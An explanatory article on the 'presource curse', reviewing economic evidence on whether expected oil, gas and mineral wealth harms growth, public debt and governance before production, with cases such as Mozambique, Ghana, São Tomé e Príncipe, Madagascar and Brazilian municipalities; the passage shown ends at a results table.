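# The presource curse and the expectation of AI wealth

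## What is the presource curse, and how could expected wealth do harm?

The presource curse is the claim that a country can suffer from oil, gas or mineral wealth before it has produced or sold any of it, because people already expect the money. It grew out of the resource curse, the older claim that countries rich in these resources tend to do worse, economically or politically, because of the income from them. Economists developed the newer claim for petroleum and mining, but similar reasoning might apply wherever a government or company counts on a large future income, and the profits that many now expect from artificial intelligence are an obvious candidate.

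### The resource curse

Both claims concern rent, which in economics means income above what it takes to keep a resource or asset in use. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $30 to find, pump and ship, including a normal return for investors, the other $40 is rent and goes to whoever controls the oil field.

*The Resource Curse Without Natural Resources* (Frynas, Wood and Hinks, 2017) reviews several ways rent can do damage. The best known is Dutch disease. Foreign money pushes up the exchange rate, so farmers and manufacturers find it harder to sell abroad, while the resource sector draws capital and workers away from them. In a study the paper cites, Torfinn Harding and Anthony Venables found that across 41 resource exporters between 1970 and 2006, each extra dollar of resource revenue was associated with about 75 cents less in other exports. Resource revenue also swings with world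 prices, which makes public budgets hard to plan. Politics can suffer too, because rulers who live on oil money need little from taxpayers and so have less reason to answer to them. These rulers may also gain more from capturing the rent and paying off supporters than from building sound institutions.

Researchers still disagree about how general these effects are. Some studies found that resources did not harm growth, or even helped it, but later re-analyses attributed those findings to the choice of countries and years. Norway and Canada largely avoided harm. Cust and Mihalyi (2017), in *Evidence for a Presource Curse?*, describe an "emerging consensus" that the outcome depends on a country's institutions at the time of discovery. Countries with strong institutions tend to gain, while those with weak ones are more likely to lose. They list Botswana, Chile and Malaysia among the countries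 that resources helped or at least did not hinder, and Nigeria and Sierra Leone among the notable failures.

### A claim about timing

The energy reporter Leigh Elston, writing as The Wildcat (2016), coined the term "presource curse" in *Mozambique and the ‘presource curse’*. In 2013 and 2014 Mozambique's government secretly borrowed over $2 billion with state backing, because it expected gas revenue to start in 2018 and make repayment easy. By 2016, after the oil price had collapsed, even a 2021 start looked optimistic, and the largest repayments fell due that year. Sam Jones, an economist at the University of Copenhagen, warned in the same column that the government might now concede large tax breaks to get the gas projects moving, so the debt could reduce the income that was supposed to repay it.

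Elston also quoted James Cust, then at the Natural Resource Governance Institute, a policy organisation. A year later, Cust and David Mihalyi adopted the term and tested the idea on data from around the world. *The Presource Curse* (Cust and Mihalyi, 2017), their article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, distinguishes the presource curse from the older idea by attributing the harm to "the promise, rather than the reality, of resource abundance".

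The term "presource curse" now covers two claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. The first is about growth. Cust and Mihalyi find that in countries with weak institutions, growth falls short of the IMF's forecasts in the years after a giant discovery, meaning an oil or gas field with at least 500 million barrels of recoverable oil equivalent. The second claim is about governance and does not require a discovery. Frynas and colleagues argue that in São Tomé e Príncipe and Madagascar, the hope of a boom was enough to do damage, although the boom never came. Cust and Mihalyi leave both countries out of their sample because neither had made a giant discovery. Frynas (2020), in *The Presource Curse in Africa*, later applied the term to this wider claim as well and added Mozambique to the cases.

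### Why borrowing early can be sensible

A government that borrows before oil production starts is not necessarily making a mistake. Economists call a discovery a news shock because people learn that output will be higher later and change their behaviour at once. *News Shocks in Open Economies* (Arezki, Ramey and Sheng, 2016) models a small country with an oil sector and access to foreign loans, where news of a discovery comes five years before production. In the model, consumption jumps as soon as the news arrives. Investment in the oil field rises, saving falls, and foreign loans cover the gap. Total output hardly changes until year five, when production starts, saving recovers and the country begins to repay.

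Their data, for up to 180 countries between 1970 and 2012, show much the same path. After a giant discovery, the current account (roughly, what a country earns from abroad minus what it spends there) worsens for about five years and then improves sharply. Norway, the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse, borrowed heavily to develop its North Sea fields, and its current account deficit approached 15 percent of GDP in 1977 before oil exports reversed it.

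A worked example makes the logic easier to see, and also the danger. Suppose a government expects a field to bring in 10 percent of today's GDP every year from year 7 onwards, without end, and can borrow at 5 percent interest. Seven years is a realistic wait: Mihalyi (2020), in *The Long Road to First Oil*, puts the average time from discovery to production at that figure, though with a very wide spread, and a quarter of the fields had yet to produce anything. The government would like to raise its spending by one constant amount, starting now. Since the income stream is simply a constant stream that begins seven years late, the amount it can afford is

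10 ÷ 1.05⁷ ≈ 7.1 percent of today's GDP a year.

By the eve of production it has spent this sum seven times. With interest, it owes

7.1 × (1.05⁷ − 1) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 58 percent of today's GDP.

From then on, the field's income of 10 percent of GDP covers spending of 7.1 percent and interest of 2.9 percent, and the debt stops growing. So a sound plan can include a debt of 58 percent of GDP before any oil is sold.

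The plan is sound only if the field produces the expected revenue on time. *How Did Africa's Prospective Petroleum Producers Fall Victim to the Presource Curse?* (Mihalyi and Scurfield, 2020) compared early forecasts with results in 12 African countries that had announced their first major finds since 2001. Four of the 12 turned out to have nothing worth developing. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Africa's New Oil and Gas Producers Must Prepare for More Disappointment* lists them as Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, São Tomé e Príncipe and Sierra Leone. In the other eight, the wait for production was on average 73 percent longer than first forecast. In the six countries with comparable figures, revenue was 63 percent lower than forecast. The table applies errors of that size to the example, assuming the government keeps to its original spending until production starts or the field fails.

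| Outcome (all figures in percent of today's GDP) | Debt by then | Yearly interest | Left to spend each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 58 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| Production starts in year 12 | 113 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Revenue is 63 percent lower | 58 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Late start and lower revenue | 113 | 5.7 | −2.0 |
| The field fails in year 7 | 58 | 2.9 | −2.9 |

In the last two rows, the government has to raise taxes or cut other spending just to stop the debt from growing. Frynas and colleagues note that governments find it much easier to raise spending than to cut it, especially where politics is unstable.

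A prudent government would allow for failure in advance. With a one-in-three chance that the field yields nothing, expected income drops from 10 to 6.7 percent of GDP, and the constant spending it supports drops from 7.1 to about 4.7 percent. If the government spent 4.7 percent and the field failed, it would still owe about 39 percent of GDP, with no oil income to repay it. A government that fears the bad outcome more than it values the good one would therefore spend even less.

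Lenders may impose some of this caution. L'Huillier, Simon and Shakhnov (2025), in *Short-Run and Long-Run News*, found that giant mineral deposits took a median of about 11 years to go from discovery to production, roughly twice as long as oil, and that the economy reacted little in the first four years after a mineral find. They argue that foreign creditors lend against capital already in place in the resource sector, so a mine a decade from production provides little collateral. The delayed reaction appears only in countries with restricted access to international finance, which fits this explanation.

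### How expectation turns into harm

Arezki and colleagues assume in their model that people know how much oil will come and when, and that people are all alike, so nobody gains by spending at someone else's expense. Neither assumption holds in real countries.

The first problem is that the commercial value of a find is rarely clear at the outset. Companies sometimes keep the details confidential, and Cust and Mihalyi add that unscrupulous investors may exaggerate them to attract attention. Ministries and firms then base their plans on over-optimistic forecasts, and newspapers repeat them to voters. Forecasts also seem to affect credit. Cust and Mihalyi estimate that investors rate a government's creditworthiness more highly when the IMF raises its growth forecast, even after allowing for the country's actual growth record. This link is no stronger after discoveries than at other times, but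 it means that a mistaken forecast can make borrowing cheaper just when a government ought to borrow less. The risks are also lopsided. If prices fall far enough, companies cancel the project and the state loses all the revenue it had counted on, whereas if prices rise, it gets only a share of the extra profit through taxes.

Expected wealth can do harm even when people are right about the oil. According to Elston, expectation of the gas boom helped push Mozambique's currency too high, which hurt other parts of the economy. This is Dutch disease, occurring before the gas was produced. Cust and Mihalyi also cite theoretical work by Wills in which a discovery sets off a recession before production begins, because prices adjust slowly. Countries with a fixed exchange rate are the most exposed. But a central bank that is free to set interest rates can prevent the recession, so it is more a problem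 of monetary policy than a curse.

Conflicting interests are harder to correct. In *The Voracity Effect*, Lane and Tornell (1999) modelled an economy with weak legal and political institutions and several powerful groups, each able to draw on the common stock of wealth through the public budget. No group has much reason to hold back, because the others can take whatever it leaves. When a windfall arrives, the groups' combined demands rise by more than the windfall, and growth falls. Lane and Tornell wrote about windfalls such as a jump in export prices, not about wealth still in the ground. Cust and Mihalyi apply the argument to discoveries, which is plausible only if the groups can get at the money early, through state loans, contracts or posts in a new oil ministry.

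Governments can raise money from expected resource wealth by selling licences. Before any drilling, companies commonly pay a signature bonus for the right to explore, without proof that the resource is worth extracting. Frynas and colleagues point out that this gives politicians who may soon lose office a reason to sell licences quickly and talk up the prospects, because the bonus comes now while any oil will enrich their successors. They can also extort bidders or strike private deals with them. Insecure office thus encourages corruption, which makes office less secure still. This behaviour can be rational even for officials who doubt that the oil exists, because they profit from other people's belief in it.

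Citizens also put pressure on governments. Collier (2017), in *The Institutional and Psychological Foundations of Natural Resource Policies*, argues that known psychological biases lead the public to favour immediate consumption over investment after a discovery, unless the government works to counter them. People also misjudge how much a discovery is worth. Cust and Mihalyi, drawing on Collier's work on Ghana, reckon that a find of 500 million barrels might bring the state only $30 for each Ghanaian over a typical 20 years of production. *Natural Resource Discoveries Citizen Expectations and Household Decisions*, a World Bank paper, uses the timing of African oil and gas announcements relative to survey interviews to estimate that discoveries raised expectations of better economic conditions by 35 percent and of better living standards by 52 percent. The overall effect appeared only in countries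 with weaker institutions. Households acted on these hopes in decisions about migration and having children, which they cannot easily reverse if the discovery brings less than they expected.

### Four conditions for harm

These mechanisms suggest four conditions that together make expected wealth dangerous. The list is a synthesis and does not appear in this form in any of the sources above.

1. There is a large future rent, and its size or date is uncertain.
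2. Some actor can spend, borrow or bargain against that rent now.
3. The beliefs on which people act exceed what eventually arrives.
4. Checks on that actor are weak.

Tanzania shows why the checks may matter most. It found large offshore gas deposits in 2010, a year after Mozambique, and its hopes for them were also premature. By late 2017 the investment had not come, and production looked many years away. Still, the government kept its debt low and wrote a fiscal rule into law, and growth rose from 6 to 7 percent. But Tanzania had also prepared less for gas than Mozambique had, so it had less to lose, and Cust conceded to Elston that it is hard to prove what would have happened otherwise.

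## Do growth and public debt worsen before production starts?

Nobody can observe how fast Mozambique would have grown if it had never found gas, and the same is true of every other country with a discovery. Cust and Mihalyi therefore compare actual growth with growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If growth falls further short of the forecast after discoveries than at other times, they call the difference a growth disappointment.

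### Growth measured against forecasts

The IMF publishes five-year growth forecasts for about 190 economies. Cust and Mihalyi average each autumn's forecast over the five years and compare it with actual growth. In their example, the IMF expects in 1990 that a country will grow by 5.1 percent a year from 1991 to 1995, but it grows by 4.7 percent, a shortfall of 0.4 percentage points a year. They do this for 185 countries and match the results with 236 giant discoveries made in 46 countries since 1988. A forecast counts as following a discovery if the country made a discovery in either of the two preceding years.

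A shortfall from the forecast proves little by itself, because IMF forecasts tend to be too high. In the full sample, forecasts average 4.5 percent, while growth averaged 4.0 percent. Cust and Mihalyi therefore include fixed effects for countries and years in their regressions. The country effects remove any permanent tendency of the IMF to overrate a particular country, and the year effects remove shocks that hit all countries at once, such as a global recession. The regressions then measure how much further a country's growth falls short of its forecast after a discovery than it usually does.

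This comparison would mislead if discoveries tended to come just before growth slowed for other reasons. Cust and Mihalyi argue that the timing is close to random, because governments and companies can decide where to explore but not the year in which they find a giant field. Ruzzante and Sobrinho (2022) tested this assumption in an IMF working paper, *The ‘Fiscal Presource Curse’*. Ten economic and political variables, including debt, growth and inflation, did not jointly predict when a country would make a giant find. Earlier discoveries did help predict later ones, probably because companies learn the local geology, so the timing is less random in countries with an established oil industry.

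The table gives the main estimates from Cust and Mihalyi, in percentage points a year. Brackets show the level at which an estimate is statistically significant. Significance at 10 percent means that chance would produce a result this large up to one time in ten if discoveries had no effect. Estimates without brackets are not significant at 10 percent. The columns do not add up exactly because they cover somewhat different countries and years.

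| After a discovery | Growth relative to forecast | Actual growth | Forecast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All giant finds | −0.83 (1%) | −0.10 | +0.46 |
| Supergiant finds only | −1.77 (10%) | −0.34 | +1.14 (1%) |
| Weak constraints on the executive | −1.35 (1%) | −0.83 (10%) | +0.63 |
| Strong constraints on the executive | −0.37 | +0.30 | +0.16 |
| A country's first giant find | −1.70 (10%) | +0.89 | +0.65 |

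If the IMF forecasts growth of 4.5 percent a year and a country falls short by the average 0.83 points, its GDP after five years is about 4 percent below the forecast. With the shortfall of 1.35 points found under weak constraints on the executive, it is about 6 percent below. "Constraints on the executive" is a score from 1 to 7 in the Polity IV dataset that measures how far other bodies limit a country's leader. Cust and Mihalyi use the score from 1980 or the nearest available year, before any of the discoveries in their sample. They therefore treat governance as a condition that affects the result, and do not test whether discoveries make governance worse.

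### Did growth fall, or were the forecasts too high?

For the average country, the evidence shows a gap between growth and forecasts, but no fall in growth. Growth changed by only −0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Cust and Mihalyi write that forecasts rise significantly after discoveries, but their estimate of that rise for all giant finds is not significant either. It is significant for supergiant finds, where forecasts rose by more than a point while growth hardly changed.

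More recent work also gives no sign of a general slump. L'Huillier and colleagues estimate that GDP was significantly higher over the first five years after a giant oil or gas find. The effect is small. For the median find, it peaked eight years after discovery, when GDP was 0.18 percent higher. They did not separate countries by the quality of their institutions, so their average could hide losses in badly governed countries.

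Cust and Mihalyi do find lower growth in countries with weak institutions, but that result is fragile. The fall of 0.83 points is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it depends on where they divide weak institutions from strong ones. They tried several cut-offs and chose 4, where the effect was largest. With a cut-off of 3 or 5, the estimated fall is about 0.67 points and not significant. The shortfall against forecasts is more robust, as it is significant at the 1 percent level with all three cut-offs.

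In the countries with the lowest score, where leaders face the fewest limits, growth relative to forecast was 1.14 percentage points a year better than usual after discoveries. If weak checks on leaders cause the harm, these countries should have done worst. The result doesn't support that explanation, though it may be noise, because the group is small and the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

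The comparison between weak and strong institutions has a related problem, because finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups differ. The shortfalls differ by about 1 point, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the margin of error at about 1.1 points either way. Cust and Mihalyi also tested five governance scores without dividing the countries into groups. Only the democracy score was significantly related to the size of the shortfall, and only at the 10 percent level. Institutions may well matter as much as Cust and Mihalyi think, but their data do not establish this.

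An alternative explanation is that IMF economists may add too much growth to their forecasts when they hear of a giant field, which Cust and Mihalyi call "analyst exuberance." They offer two main arguments against it. They argue that exuberance would make forecasts too high after discoveries everywhere, yet the shortfall is concentrated in countries with weak institutions. Exuberance should also produce the same shortfall after a first discovery as after a fifth, yet the shortfall is larger after first discoveries. They infer that the cause lies in how countries respond.

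Neither reply is decisive. Optimism can be concentrated where institutions are weak, as it was among the African citizens studied in *Natural Resource Discoveries Citizen Expectations and Household Decisions*. Forecasters might follow the same pattern, especially if they rely on information from the governments concerned. They are also most likely to guess wrong about first discoveries, because the country has no record as a producer. Cust and Mihalyi write that growth fell significantly after first discoveries, but the estimates in their tables are positive and not significant, even in countries with weak institutions.

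A comparison that doesn't rely on forecasts would be more convincing. Cust and Mihalyi make one for six countries using synthetic controls. They compare each country with a weighted mix of other countries that resembled it before the discovery, to see whether it then pulls ahead or falls behind. Malaysia, Israel and Trinidad and Tobago, which had stronger institutions, pulled ahead, while Algeria, Colombia and Mozambique fell behind. The theory predicts this pattern, but Cust and Mihalyi present the six countries as illustrations, so these cases can't establish how common it is.

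### How much of this happened before production?

The forecasts that Cust and Mihalyi use cover roughly the second to the seventh year after a discovery. L'Huillier and colleagues found that the median giant oil or gas field starts producing after six years, and about 5 percent start in the year of discovery, so some fields were already producing before the five-year forecast period ended. When Cust and Mihalyi shortened the period to one, two or three years, the shortfall was no longer significant, although the estimates had the same sign. The clearest evidence for a curse before production therefore comes from the longer forecast periods, which run closest to production.

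This leaves open a simpler explanation, that the oil arrived late. Suppose the IMF expects a field to start in year 5 and it starts in year 9. Growth will fall short of the forecast even if the government has spent nothing unwisely. Delay would also produce a larger shortfall in countries with weak institutions, since democracies bring their fields into production significantly faster, as Mihalyi later found. But delay probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. L'Huillier and colleagues put the median oil find's total lifetime value at about 9 percent of GDP. A year's output would then be perhaps 1 or 2 percent of GDP, less than the 4 percent by which GDP falls behind, although postponed investment would add to the shortfall from delay.

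Many of the countries had also been producing oil for years, so any trouble after a new discovery might come from revenue they already receive. Cust and Mihalyi's average result hardly changes when they control for existing production and earlier drilling, but controlling for production removes only the average difference between producers and other countries. Of their estimates, those for first discoveries come closest to isolating newcomers. These show a larger shortfall but no fall in growth.

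The effect disappears over longer periods. Cust and Mihalyi compare growth before and after discoveries over 15 or 20 years and find no significant difference, in countries with weak institutions or overall. Their evidence therefore points to a temporary disappointment, but it does not rule out lasting damage outside the oil sector because, as they point out, oil production raises GDP mechanically once it begins, even if the rest of the economy gains little.

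Nobody seems to have settled these questions by repeating the study. The economics index IDEAS lists no journal version of Cust and Mihalyi's working paper. None of the works it lists as citing the paper, up to 2025, is identified as a replication in its title.

### Debt and debt crises

Public debt is a more direct test because a government that expects oil money can borrow against it immediately. Ruzzante and Sobrinho combined debt figures for 169 countries, mostly for 1970 to 2012, with records of giant oil, gas and mineral discoveries. They estimated how the ratio of public debt to GDP changes in the ten years after a discovery, controlling for the previous year's debt, fixed effects like those in the growth study, and each country's long-run trend.

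Ruzzante and Sobrinho report that discoveries lead to a debt build-up of about 15 percent of GDP over the first decade. This figure adds together the extra debt outstanding in every year, so a government that owes 1.5 percent of GDP more than it otherwise would for ten years is counted as having built up 15 percent. The published coefficients imply that the debt ratio is at most about 1.9 percentage points higher in any one year, or 2.5 points after oil and gas finds. The average debt in the sample is about 50 percent of GDP, so a typical government's debt would rise from 50 to roughly 52 percent. But they treat the total as a rise in the debt level, and warn that an increase of 20 percent of GDP could make debt unsafe in a country like Mozambique.

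An increase of 2 points could easily be sensible borrowing, the kind Ruzzante and Sobrinho say theory predicts. Their results on crises are more worrying. They count a country as being in fiscal crisis when its government falls behind on its foreign debts, needs exceptionally large IMF loans, in effect defaults on its domestic debt, or loses access to lenders. Such crises are common, affecting about 24 percent of the country-years in their data. Two to four years after a giant discovery, the probability of a crisis is about 4 to 5 percentage points higher. After oil and gas discoveries, it stays higher for six or seven years.

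They also looked at external debt distress, meaning default on government debt owed abroad. This is much rarer, occurring in about 3 percent of country-years. Between three and eight years after an oil or gas discovery, its probability about doubles, rising by roughly 3 to 4 percentage points. Two extra points of debt seem unlikely to cause this in a typical country. A few governments may have borrowed very heavily, which the average would hide, or the debt may have been unusually risky because it was in foreign currency. It is unclear from Ruzzante and Sobrinho's data which explanation is right.

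The debt results have weak spots of their own:

- When Ruzzante and Sobrinho measured discoveries by their value, instead of recording only whether there was one, the effect on debt was close to zero. Bigger finds ought to encourage more borrowing. The authors reply that estimates of field size contain errors and that the valuation depends on GDP and country risk, which complicates the test.
- In data for 1980 to 2010, the effect is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.85). For 1970 to 2000 it is about as large as in the full period.
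- The effect is strongest in middle-income countries and muted in low-income ones, although the warnings about a presource curse mostly concern poor countries. The authors suggest that some of today's middle-income countries were still poor when they made their discoveries.
- For minerals alone, the main estimate is positive but not significant.

The estimated rise in debt is also larger where political institutions are weak, and not significant where they are strong. As in the growth study, this comparison does not directly establish that the two groups differ. Still, the increase in debt distress after oil and gas finds is the strongest statistical evidence that something can go wrong within a few years of a discovery.

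### What governments and forecasters expected in Africa

All 12 African countries in the study by Mihalyi and Scurfield fell short of expectations for their discoveries, their timetable or their revenue. According to the Natural Resource Governance Institute, Mauritania collected about 90 percent less revenue in 2015 than initially projected, and Niger close to 60 percent less in 2018, mainly because their fields produced less than planned. Early forecasts had Uganda producing oil in 2009, but it had still not started by January 2020, partly because of long negotiations over taxes, a domestic refinery and the route of an export pipeline.

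These findings support both sides of the argument about exuberance. Forecasters were clearly too hopeful about the oil, so part of any growth disappointment reflects bad forecasts. But governments acted on the same hopes. Several built up large debts, set up sovereign wealth funds for revenue that had not arrived, or put scarce money and staff into managing a petroleum sector that brought in little. Mihalyi and Scurfield conclude that over-optimism contributed to poor policy in some of the countries, which is a weaker claim than that discoveries generally reduce growth. Their study has no comparison group, and all 12 countries made their discoveries during a commodity boom that later ended. Local evidence from Brazil points in a similar direction. The University of Geneva's *How uncertain oil discoveries affect local governance in Brazil* finds that municipalities whose discoveries never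 led to production suffered revenue shortfalls and cuts in public goods.

Ghana shows that a government can follow a savings rule and still overspend. It made major oil discoveries in 2007 and 2010, after several years of strong growth. Cust and Mihalyi report that it saved the required $484 million of oil revenue but borrowed more than nine times as much, $4.5 billion, on international markets. It earned low interest on its savings while it paid high interest on its loans. The IMF had forecast growth of more than 7 percent between 2014 and 2016, but growth fell below 4 percent and Ghana turned to the IMF for help.

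But Ghana is only partly a case of harm before production. It began extracting oil around 2011, and the slump came later, alongside the oil price crash of 2014. The borrowing, however, started before production. Ruzzante and Sobrinho quote Paul Collier's account that between 2007 and 2011 the government sold bonds abroad and spent the proceeds mainly on consumption. This borrowing made the later fall in prices more dangerous.

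Mozambique fits the theory better because its trouble came before gas production started. After the discoveries of 2009 and 2010, the IMF forecast average growth of 7.8 percent for 2012 to 2016. By the end of that period growth had fallen to 3.3 percent, though the five-year average was closer to the forecast. Public debt roughly tripled in the decade after the discoveries, and the secret loans described earlier helped cause a debt crisis. Ruzzante and Sobrinho add that a sharp fall in the currency, natural disasters and spending on security also pushed up the debt, so the expectation of gas revenue can't explain the whole crisis.

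## Does expectation alone damage governance?

The effect of expectation is easier to isolate in São Tomé e Príncipe and Madagascar than in Mozambique, which had at least found gas. The boom never arrived in either country, so income from production cannot explain what went wrong. Frynas and colleagues followed both countries from about 1998 to 2013 and argue that hopes of a boom raised public spending and worsened corruption.

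### São Tomé e Príncipe

São Tomé e Príncipe is a small two-island state in the Gulf of Guinea, close to several established oil producers. Hopes of oil began in 1997, when the government hired ERHC, a small American company, to find investors for its offshore waters. The following year, Mobil agreed to assess the geology, and in 2000 the government agreed to share control of the most promising area with Nigeria. When Frynas and colleagues wrote, nobody had found oil in commercial quantities. By 2013 the oil companies Total and Addax had given up four of the six exploration areas in the joint zone, and nobody had developed the other two.

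Government spending rose from 24.1 percent of GDP in 1996 to 58.7 percent in 2004. In 2005 oil companies paid signature bonuses of $49 million, almost 43 percent of GDP, and in 2007 they paid another $29 million, or 20 percent. The government ran its largest deficits in 2004 and 2006, just before these payments, and its spending fell in the years they arrived. This timing is the study's best evidence that the government spent money before receiving it.

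The early contracts were also bad for the country. ERHC obtained the right to four oil blocks of its choice, although it was close to bankruptcy and had no expertise in deep-water drilling. Chrome, a Nigerian consortium, then bought control of ERHC and renegotiated the contract in 2001. ERHC still received options on a 15 percent share in two blocks in the joint zone and on all of two blocks in São Tomé's own waters, without paying a signature bonus. Nigeria also pressed São Tomé to award blocks to small, inexperienced firms with close ties to the Nigerian presidency.

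Nigerian, Angolan and Taiwanese interests funded political parties in São Tomé and Príncipe's elections of 2001 and 2002, and campaigns became more expensive. In July 2003 soldiers seized power for a week. Their main grievances were poor pay and working conditions, but the agreement under which they stepped down gave the army command access to information about the oil sector. Gerhard Seibert, a specialist on the country whom Frynas and colleagues quote, thinks oil also affected the timing of the coup, because the rebels knew that the government might be able to buy off its opponents once oil money arrived.

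### Madagascar

Madagascar had two waves of expectation. The first, in the late 1990s, was a sapphire rush. Anyone with a spade could dig, and the town of Ilakaka grew from 30 people to about 100,000 between 1998 and 2000. The government had little control over this mining and could raise little money from it. Public spending stayed at about 18 percent of GDP, and Frynas and colleagues see only a limited effect on governance.

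The second wave began around 2003, when a new president, Marc Ravalomanana, was courting foreign investors in iron, nickel and other minerals. These companies needed government permits, which rose in number from about 30 in 2002 to over 1,300 in 2008 and covered more than a third of the country by 2009. Yet the government reportedly collected only about $5 million from the administrative fee in 2008 and 2009. Frynas and colleagues suspect that companies paid for many licences through unreported bribes, though they concede they have no tangible evidence of the scale.

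Until about 2005 the permit system was fairly transparent. But in 2006 a presidential decree gave gold-mining rights to an entity under military control, and in 2008 the terms of an iron ore auction changed and became opaque. After a coup in 2009, the new government moved the power to grant permits from the mining licence office to the minister of mines. The following year the government reported receiving $100 million from China's Wuhan Iron and Steel Corporation for an exploration licence, but the company said it had paid $140 million.

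The contrast between the two waves suggests that expectations do more harm when officials can sell access to the resource. But people did mine sapphires, so control over access was not the only difference between the waves.

### New agencies and falling ratings

Both countries built new institutions for the wealth they expected. São Tomé created a natural resources ministry, a petroleum agency, an oversight commission and a public information office. Madagascar set up a mining ministry, a licensing office and a mining police force, among other bodies. The aim was largely to manage resources more effectively and transparently, but the agencies used public money and officials' attention while there was little to manage.

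The agencies also failed to prevent a decline in perceived governance, which Frynas and colleagues track with the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators. São Tomé's rating fell after 1997 and Madagascar's after 2003, though governance might have worsened even more without them.

From the late 2000s, São Tomé's rating recovered slightly, while Madagascar's continued to fall. Frynas and colleagues suggest that fading hopes of oil forced São Tomé's government to reform its finances. The timing only partly fits, because the coalition government that the IMF praised for its prudence took office in December 2012, after the recovery had begun. The country also ran large deficits in five of the six years from 2009 to 2014.

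### Other explanations for the two cases

Signature bonuses are real income, so from 2005 onwards São Tomé no longer shows the effect of expectation alone. Even the overspending in 2004 was probably a response to a payment that seemed close. Pedro Vicente's *Does Oil Corrupt?* (2007) reports that companies bid $506 million for seven blocks in the joint zone in 2003. São Tomé's 40 percent share would have been about $200 million, well over a year's GDP. But only one block was awarded in 2004, and it brought São Tomé $49 million. The government was right to expect money soon, and its main mistake may have been to overestimate the amount.

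Foreign aid could also explain some of the spending. It provided about half of São Tomé's state revenue in 2003, and the government may have spent more in 2006 because it expected debt relief. Frynas and colleagues reply that spending did not rise before a later round of debt relief in 2009. In Madagascar, public spending jumped from 15 to 25 percent of GDP between 2002 and 2004, but it had been higher before the political crisis of 2002. Donors also supported Ravalomanana, and by 2008 aid made up almost 70 percent of government revenue. Most of this aid stopped after the 2009 coup, which gave the new rulers a strong reason to seek mining money regardless of what they had expected before.

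The governance ratings can't show whether expectation alone damages governance, because they begin in 1996. São Tomé has only one rating from before hopes of oil began, which isn't enough to tell whether governance was already getting worse. Madagascar has more ratings from before 2003, but they cover the sapphire rush and the 2002 crisis.

Frynas and colleagues also compare São Tomé with Cape Verde, another former Portuguese island colony, and Madagascar with nearby Comoros. Cape Verde and Comoros did not expect a resource boom, and their growth was steadier. This somewhat supports the claim that false hopes make growth more volatile, although Cape Verde was already a more successful economy and Comoros is far smaller than Madagascar. Frynas and colleagues did not compare governance across the pairs.

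Frynas and colleagues are most cautious about violent conflict. São Tomé's 2003 coup was no more violent than the one in 1995, before the hopes of oil, and Madagascar's 2009 coup grew out of an army mutiny and a long-standing rivalry between the president and the mayor of the capital. They have no solid evidence of what the plotters thought about future resource income. According to *Resource discoveries and the political survival of dictators* (2024), large oil and gas discoveries even reduce an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 percent. In the paper's model, ruler and opposition both build up arms, and a discovery leads the opposition to delay its attack. This doesn't refute Seibert's account, because São Tomé was a democracy without a confirmed find. But expected oil doesn't generally seem to bring coups.

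### Competing for office before the oil arrives

Vicente tested the effect on corruption more directly. He argued that an expected boom makes it more valuable to be in power when the money arrives, so people compete harder for positions now. His model has two contests, one for places in the governing elite and a later one among the elite for the oil rent. In each, a person's chance of winning equals their share of everything the rivals spend on bribes, favours and other corrupt efforts. If k people compete for a prize worth V, each of them spends

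(k − 1) × V ÷ k².

Suppose 20 people compete for four places in the elite, five for each place, and the expected rent is 100. Each of the four winners will later spend 18.75 competing for the rent. Their average share of the rent is 25, so a place is worth 6.25. The 20 candidates therefore spend 1 each in the first contest, or 20 in total, before any oil revenue arrives. This early spending doubles if the expected rent doubles, and it happens even if the oil doesn't exist, as long as the candidates believe it does.

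To see whether corruption had increased, Vicente and his team interviewed 841 people in São Tomé in 2004 and 1,066 in Cape Verde in 2005 and 2006. The two countries became independent from Portugal in the same year, held their first free elections in the same month and received similar amounts of aid, but Cape Verde had no prospect of oil. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate corruption in two periods, 1991–1997 and since 2000. The questions covered 11 areas, including health care, state jobs, customs and vote buying. Most were about how far people needed personal influence to get what they wanted.

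Such questions depend on memory, and people tend to remember the past as better than it was. Interviewers therefore linked each period to events in the respondent's life, such as the birth of a first child, and generally asked only about services the person had dealt with. They also asked about changes in health care between 1991–1994 and 1994–1997, when no major event should have affected corruption. Vicente used these answers, and answers to questions about optimism, to correct for nostalgia, but the correction made little difference.

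Perceived corruption rose more in São Tomé than in Cape Verde. Across the full samples, the difference was 11 percent of the scale for customs and 10 percent for vote buying, or a little over half a point. Within São Tomé, the people most familiar with public services perceived a larger increase than the least familiar, by 21 to 38 percent of the scale. These figures compare two extremes, so they don't describe the average citizen. The published version, *Does oil corrupt?* (Vicente 2010), reports the clearest increases in vote buying, customs and the award of scholarships, at 31 to 40 percent of the scale. Scholarships fit the model because São Tomé had no university, and studying abroad was a route to future status.

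The timing makes this the best evidence from São Tomé that expectation alone can do harm. The interviews took place in April and May 2004, before the large signature bonuses arrived, so theft of that money cannot explain the answers. However, the survey measured perceptions, and news about oil and controversial contracts may have made people more suspicious even where officials behaved as before. A more concrete question produced a smaller difference. The share of people who said that parties had not handed out substantial gifts in their town fell from 26 to 19 percent in São Tomé and from 76 to 72 percent in Cape Verde. With only two countries to compare, anything else that changed in São Tomé after 1997 could be mistaken for an effect of oil.

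### Brazilian towns that never received their oil money

Erik Katovich's *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery* (2024), the Brazilian study that the University of Geneva summarises, covers many more places. Brazilian law divides part of the royalties from offshore oil among coastal municipalities by extending their boundaries out to sea, so local governments can tell whether a new field should bring them money. Katovich collected 179 announcements of major offshore discoveries between 2000 and 2017, which affected 48 municipalities. He used the size of the find, the usual delay and the oil price at the time to estimate how much each municipality could have expected. By 2017 only 18 had received at least half of that amount.

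Katovich compared these municipalities with others where companies had drilled offshore without announcing a major discovery. Local governments have no influence over whether a well succeeds or a field goes into production, so the comparison is close to a randomized experiment. He calls a municipality "disappointed" if its oil revenue grew by no more than 40 percent of the expected amount, and "satisfied" if it grew by more. The table shows his estimates for ten years after the first announcement, relative to places without a discovery.

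| Outcome | Disappointed | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue per person | −45% | +88% |
| Total spending per person | −39% | +25% |
| Public investment per person | −76% | Upward trend |
| Education spending per person | −40% | +37% |
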